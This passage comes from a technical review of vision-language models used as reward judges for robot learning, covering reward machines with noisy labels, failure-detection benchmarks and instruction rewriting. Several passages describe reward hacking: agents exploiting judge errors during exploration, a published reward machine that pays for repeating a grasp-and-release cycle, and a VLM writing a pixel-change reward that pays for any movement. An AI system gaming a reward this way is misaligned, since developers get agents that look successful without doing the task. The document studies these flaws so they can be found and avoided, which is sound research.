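The belief that the drawer is open becomes $0.0045/(0.0045+0.3284)$, or about 1.4%. After a second yes, the calculation must also include the possibility that the drawer was already open, and the belief rises to 4.9%.

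The reward comes from the same weights. For each state $u'$, RM-VLM keeps $\alpha_t[u']$, the total reward that the machine should have paid by now if it is in that state:

$$\alpha_t[u']=\frac{\sum_u w_t(u,u')\,\bigl(\delta_r(u,u')+\alpha_{t-1}[u]\bigr)}{\sum_u w_t(u,u')}.$$

It then averages these totals over the belief and pays the agent the change in the average:

$$r_t=\sum_u\tilde u_t[u]\,\alpha_t[u]-\sum_u\tilde u_{t-1}[u]\,\alpha_{t-1}[u].$$

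For the drawer, the total is 1 if it is open and 0 if it is closed, so the reward is simply the change in the belief that it is open. Six yeses followed by a no give:

| Answer | Belief that the drawer is open | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| yes | 1.4% | 0.01 |
| yes | 4.9% | 0.04 |
| yes | 13% | 0.08 |
| yes | 30% | 0.17 |
| yes | 54% | 0.24 |
| yes | 76% | 0.22 |
| no | 32% | −0.44 |

The last row shows why the formula compares running totals. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) instead multiplies the reward for each possible transition by the transition's probability. With the filter above, that method would subtract only about 0.01 after the "no", because the drawer almost certainly didn't close at that moment. More likely, it was never open and the earlier reward was a mistake.

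The filter's main weakness is that it treats errors at successive steps as independent. If the VLM mistakes a shadow for an open drawer, it will probably make the same mistake in the next frame, and ten yeses in a row would raise the belief that the drawer is open to 99%. In the robot recordings, the VLM saw only every tenth frame, and Parac and colleagues filled in the labels for the frames in between. If the filter runs at every step, as in the formulas, one wrong answer may count about ten times.

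### Twelve tasks

Parac and colleagues tested RM-VLM in three domains: GeoGrid, OGBench-Scene and MiniWorld-Pickup. OGBench-Scene has a robot arm, a cube, a drawer, a window, and two buttons that lock the drawer and window. In MiniWorld-Pickup, the agent sees a room in first person and collects coloured boxes and balls, which disappear when it picks them up. The main experiments used offline reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns only from a fixed set of recordings.

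The researchers compared RM-VLM with three methods that have no reward machine. Behaviour cloning imitates the actions in the recordings. Generative Value Learning (GVL) shows a VLM the frames in random order and asks what percentage of the whole task is complete in each one. It shuffles the frames because VLMs tend to give later frames higher percentages regardless of what they show. Success detection asks the whole-task question and gives a reward when the VLM judges the task complete. In GeoGrid and MiniWorld, where the image doesn't show which objects the agent has already visited or collected, these three methods used policies with a built-in memory.

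The table gives success rates averaged over five training runs. The last column is RM-VLM with perfect labels in place of the VLM's answers.

| Task | Behaviour cloning | GVL | Success detection | RM-VLM | Perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoGrid: Sequence | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GeoGrid: Loop | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GeoGrid: Logic | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
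| GeoGrid: Safety | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| OGBench: Open | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| OGBench: Close+Lock | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| OGBench: Cube-in-Drawer | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| OGBench: Cube+Window | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| MiniWorld: Sequence | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| MiniWorld: Logic | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
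| MiniWorld: Safety | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| MiniWorld: Alternation | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

(Loop, which repeats the triangle sequence, has no end, so its score is the number of completed rounds relative to the agent with perfect labels.)

RM-VLM did better than the other methods on every task. On eleven of the twelve, it also matched the version with perfect labels, so better answers wouldn't have helped. The MiniWorld agents that failed did so because the policy hadn't learned the task well enough.

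### The cube in the drawer

On Cube-in-Drawer, RM-VLM scored 0.87 and success detection scored 0.02, one of the largest gaps. Memory can't explain much of it, because the instruction is only to place the cube in the drawer. Splitting the question doesn't explain it well either, because one of RM-VLM's conditions, "is the cube inside the drawer?", is nearly the whole task, and the VLM answered it correctly 99.3% of the time. A simpler variant of RM-VLM's machine, without extra stages such as unlocking the drawer, still scored 0.84.

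The prompt for a single condition includes reference frames and asks for an answer for every frame shown, whereas the whole-task prompt has no reference frames and asks only for the first frame at which the task is complete. The whole-task prompt therefore yields at most one success to learn from in a recording of 1,000 steps, even if the robot puts the cube in the drawer several times. Parac and colleagues don't report how accurate the whole-task answers were, so it isn't clear whether the VLM judged badly or the reward was too rare. Asking the whole-task question frame by frame, with reference frames, would have shown which.

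The scene description in both methods' prompts states that a cube that isn't visible is inside the drawer. This rule seems safe in the simulation, but in a kitchen it would count a cup that fell behind the cabinet as put away. The experimenters also made the robot's arm transparent so that it blocked less of the view.

### Nearly useless answers about the window

The VLM's accuracy varied widely between conditions in the robot domain. These rates follow from the precision and recall that Parac and colleagues report, for the VLM and for a small classifier that they trained on its answers:

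| Condition | VLM: true positive rate | VLM: false positive rate | Classifier: true positive rate | Classifier: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer unlocked | 98% | 1% | 98% | 1% |
| Window unlocked | 96% | 2% | 98% | 1% |
| Drawer open | 90% | 33% | 97% | 25% |
| Window fully open | 40% | 30% | 38% | 30% |
| Cube in drawer | 98% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.6% |

A locked handle is red, which is easy to see. To tell whether the window is fully open, the VLM has to judge how far the window's handle has slid down the frame. The VLM answered yes in 40% of the frames where the window was fully open and in 30% of those where it wasn't, so its answer barely helped to tell the two apart. Always answering no would have been right 64% of the time, compared with 59% for the VLM.

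RM-VLM still opened both the drawer and the window 98% of the time. Its machine specifies that the window must be unlocked before it can open, and the VLM recognised unlocking reliably, so wrongly judging a locked window to be open had little effect. The success came largely from knowledge about locks that someone had put into the system.

Parac and colleagues compared the full belief with two simpler trackers from *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024). The naive tracker treats every answer as correct. The other keeps a belief, but without the prior that links conditions to each other and to the stage of the task. On the window-and-drawer task, they scored 0.59 and 0.49, respectively. But both used machines without the extra stages for unlocking, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the filter from that of the better machine.

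Close+Lock is the only task where wrong answers clearly lowered the success rate, from 0.97 with perfect labels to 0.53 with the VLM's labels. In this task the robot must close the drawer and the window and then lock both, so the reward depends on the VLM detecting that they are closed. A different learning algorithm reached 0.92 with the VLM's labels, which suggests that some algorithms tolerate these errors much better. But the same algorithm did worse on the two cube tasks, reaching 0.61 and 0.47.

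### Training a classifier on the VLM's answers

RM-VLM's policy needs the belief as an input even after training, so the agent still needs answers to the questions while it acts. Because querying the VLM at every step would be too slow, Parac and colleagues distilled its answers by training a small image classifier to reproduce them. Labelling the robot recordings took about 70 GPU-hours, but all four robot tasks could share the result.

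The classifier can be more accurate than the VLM it learned from. In GeoGrid, accuracy rose from 99.6% to nearly 100%. If the VLM's mistakes vary between similar frames, the classifier can't reproduce them all and learns the usual answer, which is the right one. But if the VLM gets the same kind of frame wrong every time, the classifier learns the mistake, which is probably why its answers about the window were no better than the VLM's.

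In GeoGrid, Parac and colleagues also trained agents online, from scratch, with the classifier providing the labels. These agents did as well as agents whose classifier had learned from correct labels. Reward hacking would be most likely to appear in online training, because exploration can lead the agent to situations in which the judge is wrong. But this classifier made almost no mistakes, so there was little for the agents to exploit. Nobody has yet tried the method online with a condition like the window. Offline training is a weaker test for reward hacking because the policy can't find errors through exploration.

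### Adding errors on purpose

The VLM was so accurate in GeoGrid that the choice of tracker made no difference. Parac and colleagues therefore took the correct labels for two tasks and flipped each one at random with a fixed probability, both in training and in testing:

| Labels flipped | Logic, naive | Logic, belief | Safety, naive | Safety, belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
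| 0.5% | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 2% | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.79 |

Small error rates add up here as they did in ViPlan. In Logic, the agent has to visit all six objects, first the red ones, then the blue, then the green. With 2% of labels flipped, the naive tracker ended up in the wrong state in 46% of episodes. The belief tracker lost much less, and the prior was an important reason. A belief tracker without it scored 0.00 on Logic at the same error rate.

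The filter also requires an estimate of the flip rate, which is how often the VLM is wrong. When the true rate was 2%, assuming half or double that rate made little difference. When it was 5%, assuming double that rate reduced success on Logic from 0.52 to 0.00, because the belief became too spread out to learn from.

These tests are easier than they look because their errors are independent random flips, the kind the filter assumes. A VLM that misjudges the window for fifty frames in a row would be a harder test.

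### What people supplied

Parac and colleagues tested separately whether the language model can write conditions and machines. Over ten runs for each of the twelve tasks, its conditions always covered those an expert had chosen. Its machines were equivalent to the expert's in 114 of 120 runs, and the other six were malformed. When the model was given the expert's conditions, all 120 machines were correct. Writing a separate machine for each independent part of a task clearly helped. When the model wrote one machine for the whole task, only 87 of 120 were correct, and it failed every time on the three robot tasks whose parts can happen in more than one order.

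But Parac and colleagues didn't train a policy with any of these generated machines. For the success rates above, they used conditions, machines and priors written by experts. Since 95% of the generated machines were correct, the results would probably be similar for most tasks, but they didn't run the whole system from instruction to policy.

The language model also received a list of physical constraints that a person had written for each domain. One constraint, for example, was that the drawer must be unlocked before it can open. Some entries were closer to advice on designing the machine. The MiniWorld list included an instruction to add a transition to the rejecting state for every pickup in the wrong order. Someone would have to write another list for each new environment.

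The true and false positive rates came from recordings with correct labels, which a user in a real kitchen would have to add by hand. Parac and colleagues also tested each policy repeatedly during training and kept the version with the highest true success rate. They did this for every method, so the comparison is fair, but choosing a version this way requires a reliable success signal, which the VLM was supposed to replace.

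A missing condition could also go unnoticed. The prompt asks only for conditions that the task descriptions refer to directly, and the check compares those conditions with an expert's list. If both lists leave out "is the cup unbroken?", the machine still counts as correct.

### Memory or smaller questions?

RM-VLM gives the agent smaller questions and a record of the past, both of which the single-question methods lack. Parac and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the two using GVL's progress estimates in GeoGrid. They recorded 200 episodes in which the agent took the best route, and measured the rank correlation between the estimated progress and the actual order of the frames. A score of 1 means the estimates rise with every frame.

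RM-VLM tests splitting a task into separate questions, using the task "reach a red object or a triangle". Asking one question about the whole task scored 0.931, while asking two separate questions and taking the higher estimate for each frame scored 0.944. Both scores have a standard error of 0.010, so the difference could easily be chance.

To test memory, they used "reach a triangle, then a circle":

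| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One question, ordinary images | 0.541 |
| One question, visited objects turn yellow | 0.878 |
| Episode divided where the VLM says the agent reached the triangle | 0.986 |

The yellow markers add only memory, since the question stays the same. They account for 0.337 of the total gain of 0.445, or about three quarters. Dividing the episode also gives the VLM a simpler question in each half, which may account for the rest.

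Even a correlation of 0.986 is weaker evidence for the quality of the VLM's estimates than it seems. If the two halves of the episode were equally long and every frame in the second ranked above every frame in the first, the correlation would be about 0.75 even with random estimates within each half, so most of the score can come from dividing the episode in the right place.

This suggests that memory is the main benefit when order matters, but there is little evidence on splitting. An "or" question is an easy test, because the VLM can ignore whichever object is farther away. The drawer task needs an "and", which Parac and colleagues didn't test. They also measured progress along perfect routes, not how accurately the method judges success.

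The reward machine also gives partial credit for each stage, an advantage that is easy to confuse with the other two. RM-VLM values each state of the machine by multiplying by 0.9 for every transition left before the reward. The three states of the triangle task are worth 0.73, 0.81 and 0.90, and the agent earns the difference as potential-based shaping. On Li and colleagues' version of Logic, agents with a reward machine and a well-trained labelling function scored 0.00 without shaping, and 0.94 with shaping based on both the stage and the agent's progress within it. So the VLM's judgement may not be the only reason success detection scores 0.00 on Logic. The comparison is only suggestive, because Li and colleagues' agents learned online, but a fair test of splitting would give the single-question method partial credit too.

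### Why the minimum is too optimistic

RM-VLM can also reward progress within a stage, using GVL to estimate how close the agent is to making each condition true. If a transition requires several conditions at once, the system takes the lowest estimate, and if any one of several is enough, it takes the highest. Li and colleagues introduced this rule and proved that the lowest estimate is never too low and is often too high.

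Suppose that the agent has to reach the red circle on the other side of the board, and is standing next to a red triangle and a green circle. It is one step from "on red" and one step from "on a circle", so both estimates are high, and so is their minimum. But no single step makes both conditions true. Meeting both at once requires meeting each one, so the pair is at least as hard to reach as the harder of the two. It can be much harder, or even impossible, as with "the drawer is open" and "the drawer is closed", and the separate estimates don't show when this is the case.

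With accurate progress estimates, this extra reward made agents learn faster at first on some GeoGrid tasks. It didn't help on Logic and Safety, and Parac and colleagues attribute this to the minimum. Across the twelve tasks, it made little difference to final success. Splitting the question loses information here, because "How close is the agent to the red circle?" has a sensible answer that can't be worked out from separate answers about "red" and "circle".

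### ARM-FM: reading the conditions from the simulator

In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) also had a language model, GPT-4o, write reward machines from instructions. They had it write a short program to check each condition in the simulator, whereas RM-VLM asks a VLM. To check whether the agent has a key, for instance, the program reads which object the agent is carrying. This is fast and usually exact, but it works only where a program can look up such information. *ARM-FM* mentions that queries to other models could replace the programs, which is essentially what RM-VLM does.

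With these machines, agents solved three long tasks with keys and doors. The same algorithm made no progress on these tasks, either on its own or with a curiosity bonus. Another agent learned to mine a diamond in a game similar to Minecraft, where it first had to collect wood, stone and iron. For comparison, Creus Castanyer and colleagues used CLIP, an older model, to reward agents in the grid world according to how well the image matched a description of the finished task. Those agents learned nothing. This is weak evidence against asking a current model a single question, since CLIP only measures the similarity between images and text and can't reason about an image.

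Even when the answers are exact, the machine itself can contain mistakes. In one task, GPT-4o's machine didn't account for the agent dropping the key until a person pointed this out. In another, the machine gave too few intermediate rewards. In the robot tasks, its reward values led the arm to grasp the object and then not move it, so a person had to adjust them. The programs can be wrong too. One program treats the agent as having entered the goal room if it is in the five leftmost columns, and a comment in the code calls this an "example check".

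The reward machine that Creus Castanyer and colleagues published for the robot tasks rewards the agent for repeating a cycle of actions, although they write that none of their machines does this. The agent gains 0.2 for approaching the object and 0.4 for grasping it, then loses 0.4 when the arm lets go, which returns the machine to its starting state. The agent can repeat this cycle and gain 0.2 each time. Agents still reached high success rates on most of the robot tasks, perhaps because the reward for finishing is 1.5. RM-VLM's partial credit for stages avoids the problem because it is potential-based.

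## FailBench and Demo2Reward: how far a single question can go

RM-VLM outscored a detector that asked one question about the whole task, but that detector lacked the reference frames that RM-VLM's smaller questions included. A stronger single-question detector would put more work into its one judgement. Researchers have tried this with better models, cropped images, rewritten instructions, and a written description of the video before the verdict.

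### Thirteen detectors, fourteen sources

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) measures how well models answer the plain question of whether a robot succeeded. Its 2,197 recorded attempts, 1,176 of them failures, come from 12 collections of real robot data and 2 simulated ones. Most earlier benchmarks came from a single project, whose researchers often created the failures themselves, for instance by altering a successful recording. A detector can do well on altered recordings by recognising traces of the alteration. About three quarters of the failures in FailBench occurred naturally.

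Each of 13 models received the instruction and the recording, then gave one verdict. The main score is balanced accuracy, averaged over the 13 sources that contain both successes and failures. Gemini 3 Flash came first with 0.77, ahead of Gemma-4-31B with 0.75 and GPT-4o with 0.69. The 13 models don't include the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra.

A score of 0.77 means roughly one verdict in four is wrong. How much this harms training depends on how often the robot succeeds. Suppose the detector misjudges 23% of successes and 23% of failures, and an unskilled policy succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts. The detector then accepts about 8 successes and 21 failures, so nearly three quarters of the rewards go to failed attempts.

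Five of the detectors were VLMs that other teams had fine-tuned on robot failures, and each scored below the model it started from, three by 4 to 9 points and two by less than half a point. One of the five, RoboFAC-7B, labelled 28 of 30 successes as failures. Its published accuracy of 80.6% came from a test set in which 79.7% of the attempts were failures, so a model that always answered "failure" would have scored almost as high.

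### Motion is easier to see than contact

Scores varied much more between sources than the averages suggest:

| Source | Attempts | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma-4-31B | Mean of 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFAC | Six tasks with deliberate mistakes | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| PhAIL | Moving items from bin to bin | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| RH20T | Many tasks, with a person steering the robot | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
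| REASSEMBLE | Fitting parts on an assembly board | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

Navasardyan and colleagues attribute the spread to the kind of evidence needed for a verdict. The best detectors are close to saturation on tasks where success is visible as an object moving to a new place, but close to chance when success depends on contact, such as whether a peg is fully seated or the gripper has closed on something. No model exceeded 0.60 on the assembly tasks of REASSEMBLE. A detector that scores 0.60 and accepts 90% of real successes also accepts 70% of failures.

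The explanation is plausible, but Navasardyan and colleagues didn't label the attempts by the kind of evidence they need. They informally inspected a small share of the errors, mostly Gemma's, and state that these observations have no statistical support. PhAIL fits the pattern only partly. Its task consists entirely of moving objects, and 61 of its 67 failures are timeouts, yet Gemma scored only 0.67 on it. PhAIL has just 13 successes, though, so a few verdicts can shift the score a lot. The ceiling of 0.60 isn't firm either, because in later runs with less random settings, Gemma reached 0.61 on REASSEMBLE, and 0.65 when everything outside the relevant part of the image was black.

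If the explanation is right, it limits what splitting a task into several questions can achieve. A designer could divide "insert the peg" into "is the gripper holding the peg?", "is the peg above the hole?" and "is the peg fully seated?" The last question depends on the same few pixels as the original one, so it is just as hard. Splitting does show the designer which answer to distrust, and the designer can then use other data to get that answer. Four of FailBench's sources recorded force or sound, but none of the detectors received those recordings.

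Sometimes asking a different question about the same fact is enough. In the drawer task, "is the gripper holding the cup?", which is about contact, can be replaced with "did the cup rise with the gripper?", which is about motion and can be answered from a few frames. The robot can also measure how far its gripper has closed.

### When the evidence is ambiguous

Navasardyan and colleagues found that Gemma's written reasoning often included the key reason to doubt success, but the model answered "success" anyway. In one failed attempt to put a toy in a drawer, the reasoning raised the question of whether the toy was in the drawer or just at its opening, but never resolved it. In another, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl. The bowl stayed empty in every later frame, but Gemma's reasoning described the apple as clearly visible inside it. In a third, three cameras filmed a gripper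 beside some grapes. The gripper seemed to hold the grapes from one angle, but the other two showed them still on the table, and Gemma accepted the attempt.

One source contains only failures, 30 in total. Gemini 3 Flash accepted 60% of them as successes and Gemma accepted 27%. RoboFAC-7B rejected all 30, so not every model leans towards success.

Navasardyan and colleagues also report that more reasoning doesn't remove the bias, because Gemma wrote 1,868 characters on average before a wrong verdict and 1,464 before a right one. But Gemma may just have written more about harder cases. Testing the claim would require varying how much the same model can reason about the same recordings.

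A majority vote of the three best detectors scored 0.78 and cost about three times as much as the best detector alone, which scored 0.76. On the assembly tasks, the vote scored 0.55.

### Cropping the picture

A seated peg may differ from an unseated one by only a few dozen pixels in a view of the whole table. Navasardyan and colleagues therefore showed Gemini 3 Flash four frames and had it draw a rectangle around the region that would show whether the task had succeeded. They then cropped the recording to that rectangle and asked the usual question. Average balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797.

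The crop corrected 223 verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong. It helped most where the object that determined success was small in a wide view, with a gain of 10.7 points on one simulated source, but it lowered the score on PhAIL by 4.5 points. On REASSEMBLE the score rose 2.3 points, from 0.567 to 0.591, which is still little better than chance.

Cropping could work better with a list of questions, because each condition could have its own crop. The cup and the drawer front may be far apart in the image, so a single crop containing both would still include much of the scene. FailBench did not test separate crops.

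### Small questions can also be hard

Each of the 240 questions in *MotorMind* concerns a local subgoal, such as grasping a handle, so they resemble the questions that splitting produces. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, picked moments from expert demonstrations in LIBERO and used the simulator's record to draft questions and answers. A human expert then corrected them. Eighty ask for the next action, eighty ask whether the change between two moments advanced the subgoal, and eighty ask whether the subgoal is met at a given moment. The models received one view of the scene and one from the robot's wrist.

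| Model | Next action | Progress | Completion | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 76.3% | 82.5% | 8.7 s |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 36.3% | 55.0% | 65.0% | 0.3 s |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 37.5% | 52.5% | 58.8% | 0.4 s |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 18.8% | 50.0% | 62.5% | 3.0 s |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | 18.8% | 43.8% | 50.0% | 0.6 s |
| HY-Embodied-0.5 | 20.0% | 50.0% | 47.5% | 0.4 s |

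The columns are not directly comparable. The next action has 14 possible answers, so guessing would give about 7%, while progress and completion are yes/no questions. Relative to guessing, several models did best at choosing the action, and their judgements of progress were little better than chance. Only GPT-6 Astra was clearly better than guessing on progress.

The completion column matters most for a success detector. If four answers were each right 82.5% of the time and their errors were independent, all four would be right in only 46% of cases. These questions are probably harder than those in a typical list, though, because many of the "no" cases show correct progress that falls just short of the criterion, such as an object that is in the right place but still in the gripper. Codex also chose segments with a visible change, so missing evidence can't explain most of the errors. The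 results weaken the assumption that narrowing a question makes it easy.

### Rewriting the instruction

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* begins with an experiment in which a single question fails. The researchers asked Qwen3-VL-8B at every step whether a simulated robot had put a nut on a peg, and used the answers as the reward. The reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. In the demonstrations for this task, the model had answered yes more often to clips that ended before success (5.3%) than to clips that ended in success (0.6%).

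Their method, Demo2Reward, leaves the model unchanged and rewrites its instruction before training starts. It needs three demonstrations in simulation or ten on a real robot, with a person or the simulator marking the frames in which the task is complete. The procedure has four steps:

1. Cut each demonstration into clips that all start at the beginning and end at successive frames. A demonstration of 100 frames gives 100 clips, each with a known answer.
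2. Have the detector judge every clip with the current instruction.
3. Show a second VLM the instruction, one labelled demonstration, the error rates and five misjudged clips, and ask it for a better instruction.
4. Test the new instruction on all the clips and keep it only if its score is higher. Then repeat, for 100 rounds in total.

The score of an instruction $p$ is

$$\widehat{\mathcal O}(p)=\mathrm{TNR}(p)+0.01\,\mathrm{TPR}(p),$$

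where TPR is the true positive rate and TNR, the true negative rate, is one minus the false positive rate. The small weight makes false positives extremely expensive. An instruction that always leads to "no" scores 1.00. One that catches every success but also accepts 2% of the unfinished clips scores $0.98+0.01=0.99$, so the search prefers the useless instruction. Once a run reaches such an instruction it rarely escapes, and the researchers therefore ran the search ten times and kept the best result.

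One task was to pick up a can and put it in the right one of four containers. The original instruction described the scene and ended with "The robot must place the can into its corresponding container." The rewritten one tells the detector to accept the final frame only under these conditions:

- The red can sits fully and stably inside a compartment.
- The arm and gripper are not moving.
- The gripper has let go of the can.

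The score rose from $0.739+0.010=0.749$ to $1+0.0069=1.0069$. The rewritten instruction is already a short list of conditions, which the model checks in a single answer. It also has a coverage gap the original didn't have, because it accepts any compartment. The can always went to the right compartment in the demonstrations, so no clip could reveal the omission.

The error rates before and after show what the weight on false positives did:

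| Task | True positive rate, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Can into container | 100% → 68.8% | 26.1% → 0% |
| Nut onto peg (Meta-World) | 0.6% → 14.9% | 5.3% → 0% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 41.3% | 0% → 0% |
| Square nut onto square peg | 33.3% → 6.7% | 1.4% → 0% |

These rates are optimistic because they come from the same clips that guided the search. The clips also contain no failed attempts. Every "no" clip comes from early in a successful demonstration, as in EAGER's training data, so the search tests whether the detector answers yes too soon, but not whether it answers yes to a failed attempt.

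### The green dot

For the Coffee-Push task, the original instruction was "Push a mug under a coffee machine." The best rewritten version requires the final frame to show the white mug fully under the red machine and a small green dot near the spout. If the dot is absent, the answer must be 0.

The green dot is unrelated to coffee and may be a marker that the simulator draws at the target position. The rewritten instruction for pulling a box similarly mentions a "green ball" that the box should end up next to. The dot helped the detector agree with the labels in this scene, but a real kitchen would have no dot, and a detector that followed the instruction there would reject every success. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* acknowledges that the method could overfit if the visual conditions change after the demonstrations.

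Two more searches for the same task produced instructions that don't mention the dot and require only that the mug be under the spout. Policies trained with the three versions reached similar success rates, so the dot was unnecessary. For closing a box, two alternative instructions require the robot to lift the box off the table, which isn't part of the task, but they also worked about as well as the main version.

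The wording may therefore matter less as a definition of success than for how it happens to steer the model. In the real-robot task, for example, the robot holds a lid and must move it onto a pot. The experimenters judged success by the gripper's position, so the robot didn't have to let go. Under the rewritten instruction, however, the task is incomplete while the gripper touches the lid. Training still went well, which suggests that the model didn't apply this condition strictly. A person who checks such an instruction for sense can catch the green dot, but can't be sure which of the other conditions the model uses.

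### Training with the rewritten instructions

In the main experiments, the detector judged each episode once, from five evenly spaced frames. Most agents learned with IBRL, an algorithm that starts from a policy trained to imitate demonstrations. On four tasks in Meta-World, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, the rewritten instructions raised success rates by up to 40% over the original ones. On Coffee-Push, agents trained with the rewritten instructions did almost as well as those trained on the simulator's true reward, though even the true reward led to peak success rates of only about 60% to 80% on these tasks. On the real robot, the policy trained with the rewritten instruction did about as well as with the true reward, and after around 100 episodes its success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction.

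The square nut task gives the best evidence for the harsh weighting. The rewritten instruction recognised only one in fifteen of the successes among the clips, down from one in three, and lowered the false positive rate only from 1.4% to zero. Agents still learned better with it than with the original instruction. The rates on an agent's own attempts may differ from those on the clips, but the result fits the view that a detector that misses successes is safer than one that accepts failures.

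The researchers also varied the detector with the original instruction on two tasks. Every change they tried either hurt training or failed to help much:

- showing the full video instead of five frames
- showing only the last frame
- asking for a written explanation with the verdict
- adding a successful demonstration to the prompt
- using the 32-billion-parameter version of the model

One suggested explanation is that longer inputs make judging harder for the model. This could explain the results for the full video, the explanation and the added demonstration, but not the result for the last frame alone, which is a shorter input than five frames. The last frame probably did worse because it leaves out evidence.

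### Describing the video before judging it

*D&A* ("Describe and Assess") reports the opposite experience with written text. The method addresses a bias that the researchers saw when they told a VLM what the robot was supposed to do. They showed GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and asked it for rewards for unfolding the shirt. The model wrote a program that measured how many pixels changed between frames, which rewards any movement.

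D&A separates the evidence from the goal:

1. One query sees the instruction and the video and lists the objects in the scene, including irrelevant ones.
2. Another sees the video and the list, without the instruction, and describes each of about eight frames. The prompt tells the model not to judge what the robot is trying to do.
3. A last query sees the instruction and the descriptions, without the video. The model first writes what the scene would look like if the task were complete, then gives each frame a percentage.

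The verdict is still a single number, and it can be based on anything in the description, not only on answers to a fixed list of questions. But it leaves out whatever the description omits, including exact distances. Partial credit can also be generous. A robot that had to measure exactly 16 grams of coffee and stopped at 14.8 received a final score of 92%.

The researchers tested each part with Gemini 3.7 Flash. The score measures how well the model ranks good, mediocre and failed attempts, where 1 is a perfect ranking and −1 a reversed one:

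| Method | Without a written success criterion | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the video directly | 0.486 | 0.561 |
| Describe first, without a list of objects | 0.343 | 0.457 |
| Describe first, with a list of objects | 0.546 | 0.626 |

Writing the criterion improved every version. Separating description from judgement made results worse unless the description was given the list of objects, because a model that doesn't know the task can leave out the object that matters. The paper's text reports gains over direct judgement of 0.18 for the criterion and 0.26 for the full method, but the gains calculated from these scores are about 0.08 and 0.14.

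Stronger models improved D&A further. On the same benchmark, it scored 0.714 with GPT-6 Astra and 0.734 with Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 0.648 for Robometer, the best model trained specially on robot data. But Argon did equally well when it judged the video directly. The researchers suspect that Argon had trained on the benchmark, because D&A still helped it on 54 recordings they had made themselves. On another benchmark, D&A with GPT-6 Astra had an average error of 0.63, the same as GPT-5.5 when asked directly with maximum reasoning. So part of D&A's advantage may disappear as models improve.

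In real training, a robot had to put fruit in a bowl but kept grabbing an ice cream cone, and initially succeeded 10% of the time. With D&A's scores as the reward, it reached 100% in about 90 minutes. With TOPReward, which uses the probability that a VLM assigns to the word "True", it ended at 5%. TOPReward is a different method and ran on a smaller model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of describing first. D&A's reward was also the raw percentage at each step, which could teach a robot to linger just short of the goal if finishing ended the episode.

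D&A can also explain a failure without a list of questions. In one experiment, a language model wrote programs for a simulated robot, with up to 25 attempts at each task. Its success rate was 40.6% when it saw its earlier programs and whether they had worked, and 51.4% when it also saw D&A's written feedback. Each evaluation takes around 25 seconds with recent Gemini models and costs about 4 cents, which is acceptable once per attempt but far too slow for every step.

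### Do sub-questions help a VLM?

Research on ordinary photographs gives a more direct test of splitting. Khan, BG and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Question Decomposition for Zero-Shot VQA*, used 22,000 questions that require some reasoning, for which people had already written simpler sub-questions. For "Can I eat this banana?", a sub-question might ask what colour it is. The models, two sizes of BLIP-2, are now very old, so the pattern matters more than the scores:

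| What the model received with the main question | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.0% | 79.1% |
| A human sub-question and the human answer | 88.6% | 89.8% |
| A human sub-question and the model's own answer | 84.0% | 83.9% |
| A human sub-question without an answer | 83.3% | 84.1% |

Without human answers, most of the gain came from the sub-questions themselves, which presumably pointed the model to the relevant part of the image. The model's own answers added almost nothing. A success detector might benefit similarly from a single prompt that mentions the important conditions, as Demo2Reward's instructions do.

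When the models wrote the sub-questions themselves, the results were worse. On one set of questions, the smaller BLIP-2 corrected about 8% of its wrong answers but changed about 11% of its right ones to wrong ones. It had initially been right about half the time, so accuracy fell by roughly 1.5 points. Khan and colleagues then used sub-questions only when the model had low confidence in its first answer, and report improvements on all eight of their datasets. A robot judge could do the same by asking the whole-task question first and the sub-questions only when the answer is uncertain. But this would miss confident mistakes, such as Gemma reporting an apple in an empty bowl.

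Training a model to ask itself questions has so far added little. Amjith (2026), in *Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models*, trained a three-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it only if it wrote at least one sub-question and reached the right answer. It scored 52.2% on 500 questions about photographs, compared with 46.8% before training and 51.6% when trained to answer directly instead. The two trained versions differ by three questions, which is well within chance. The results table also lists the directly trained model a second time, with the same prompt, at 47.0%, so one of the two entries is probably mislabeled.

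On simple scenes of coloured shapes, the self-questioning model scored 97.6% when it answered directly and 81.0% when it had to write sub-questions first. In these tests, the model reads its own sub-answers and can override them in its final answer, whereas a fixed rule that combines answers into a robot's reward treats every answer as correct.

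## Web-Shepherd and the Universal Verifier: checklists for computer-use agents

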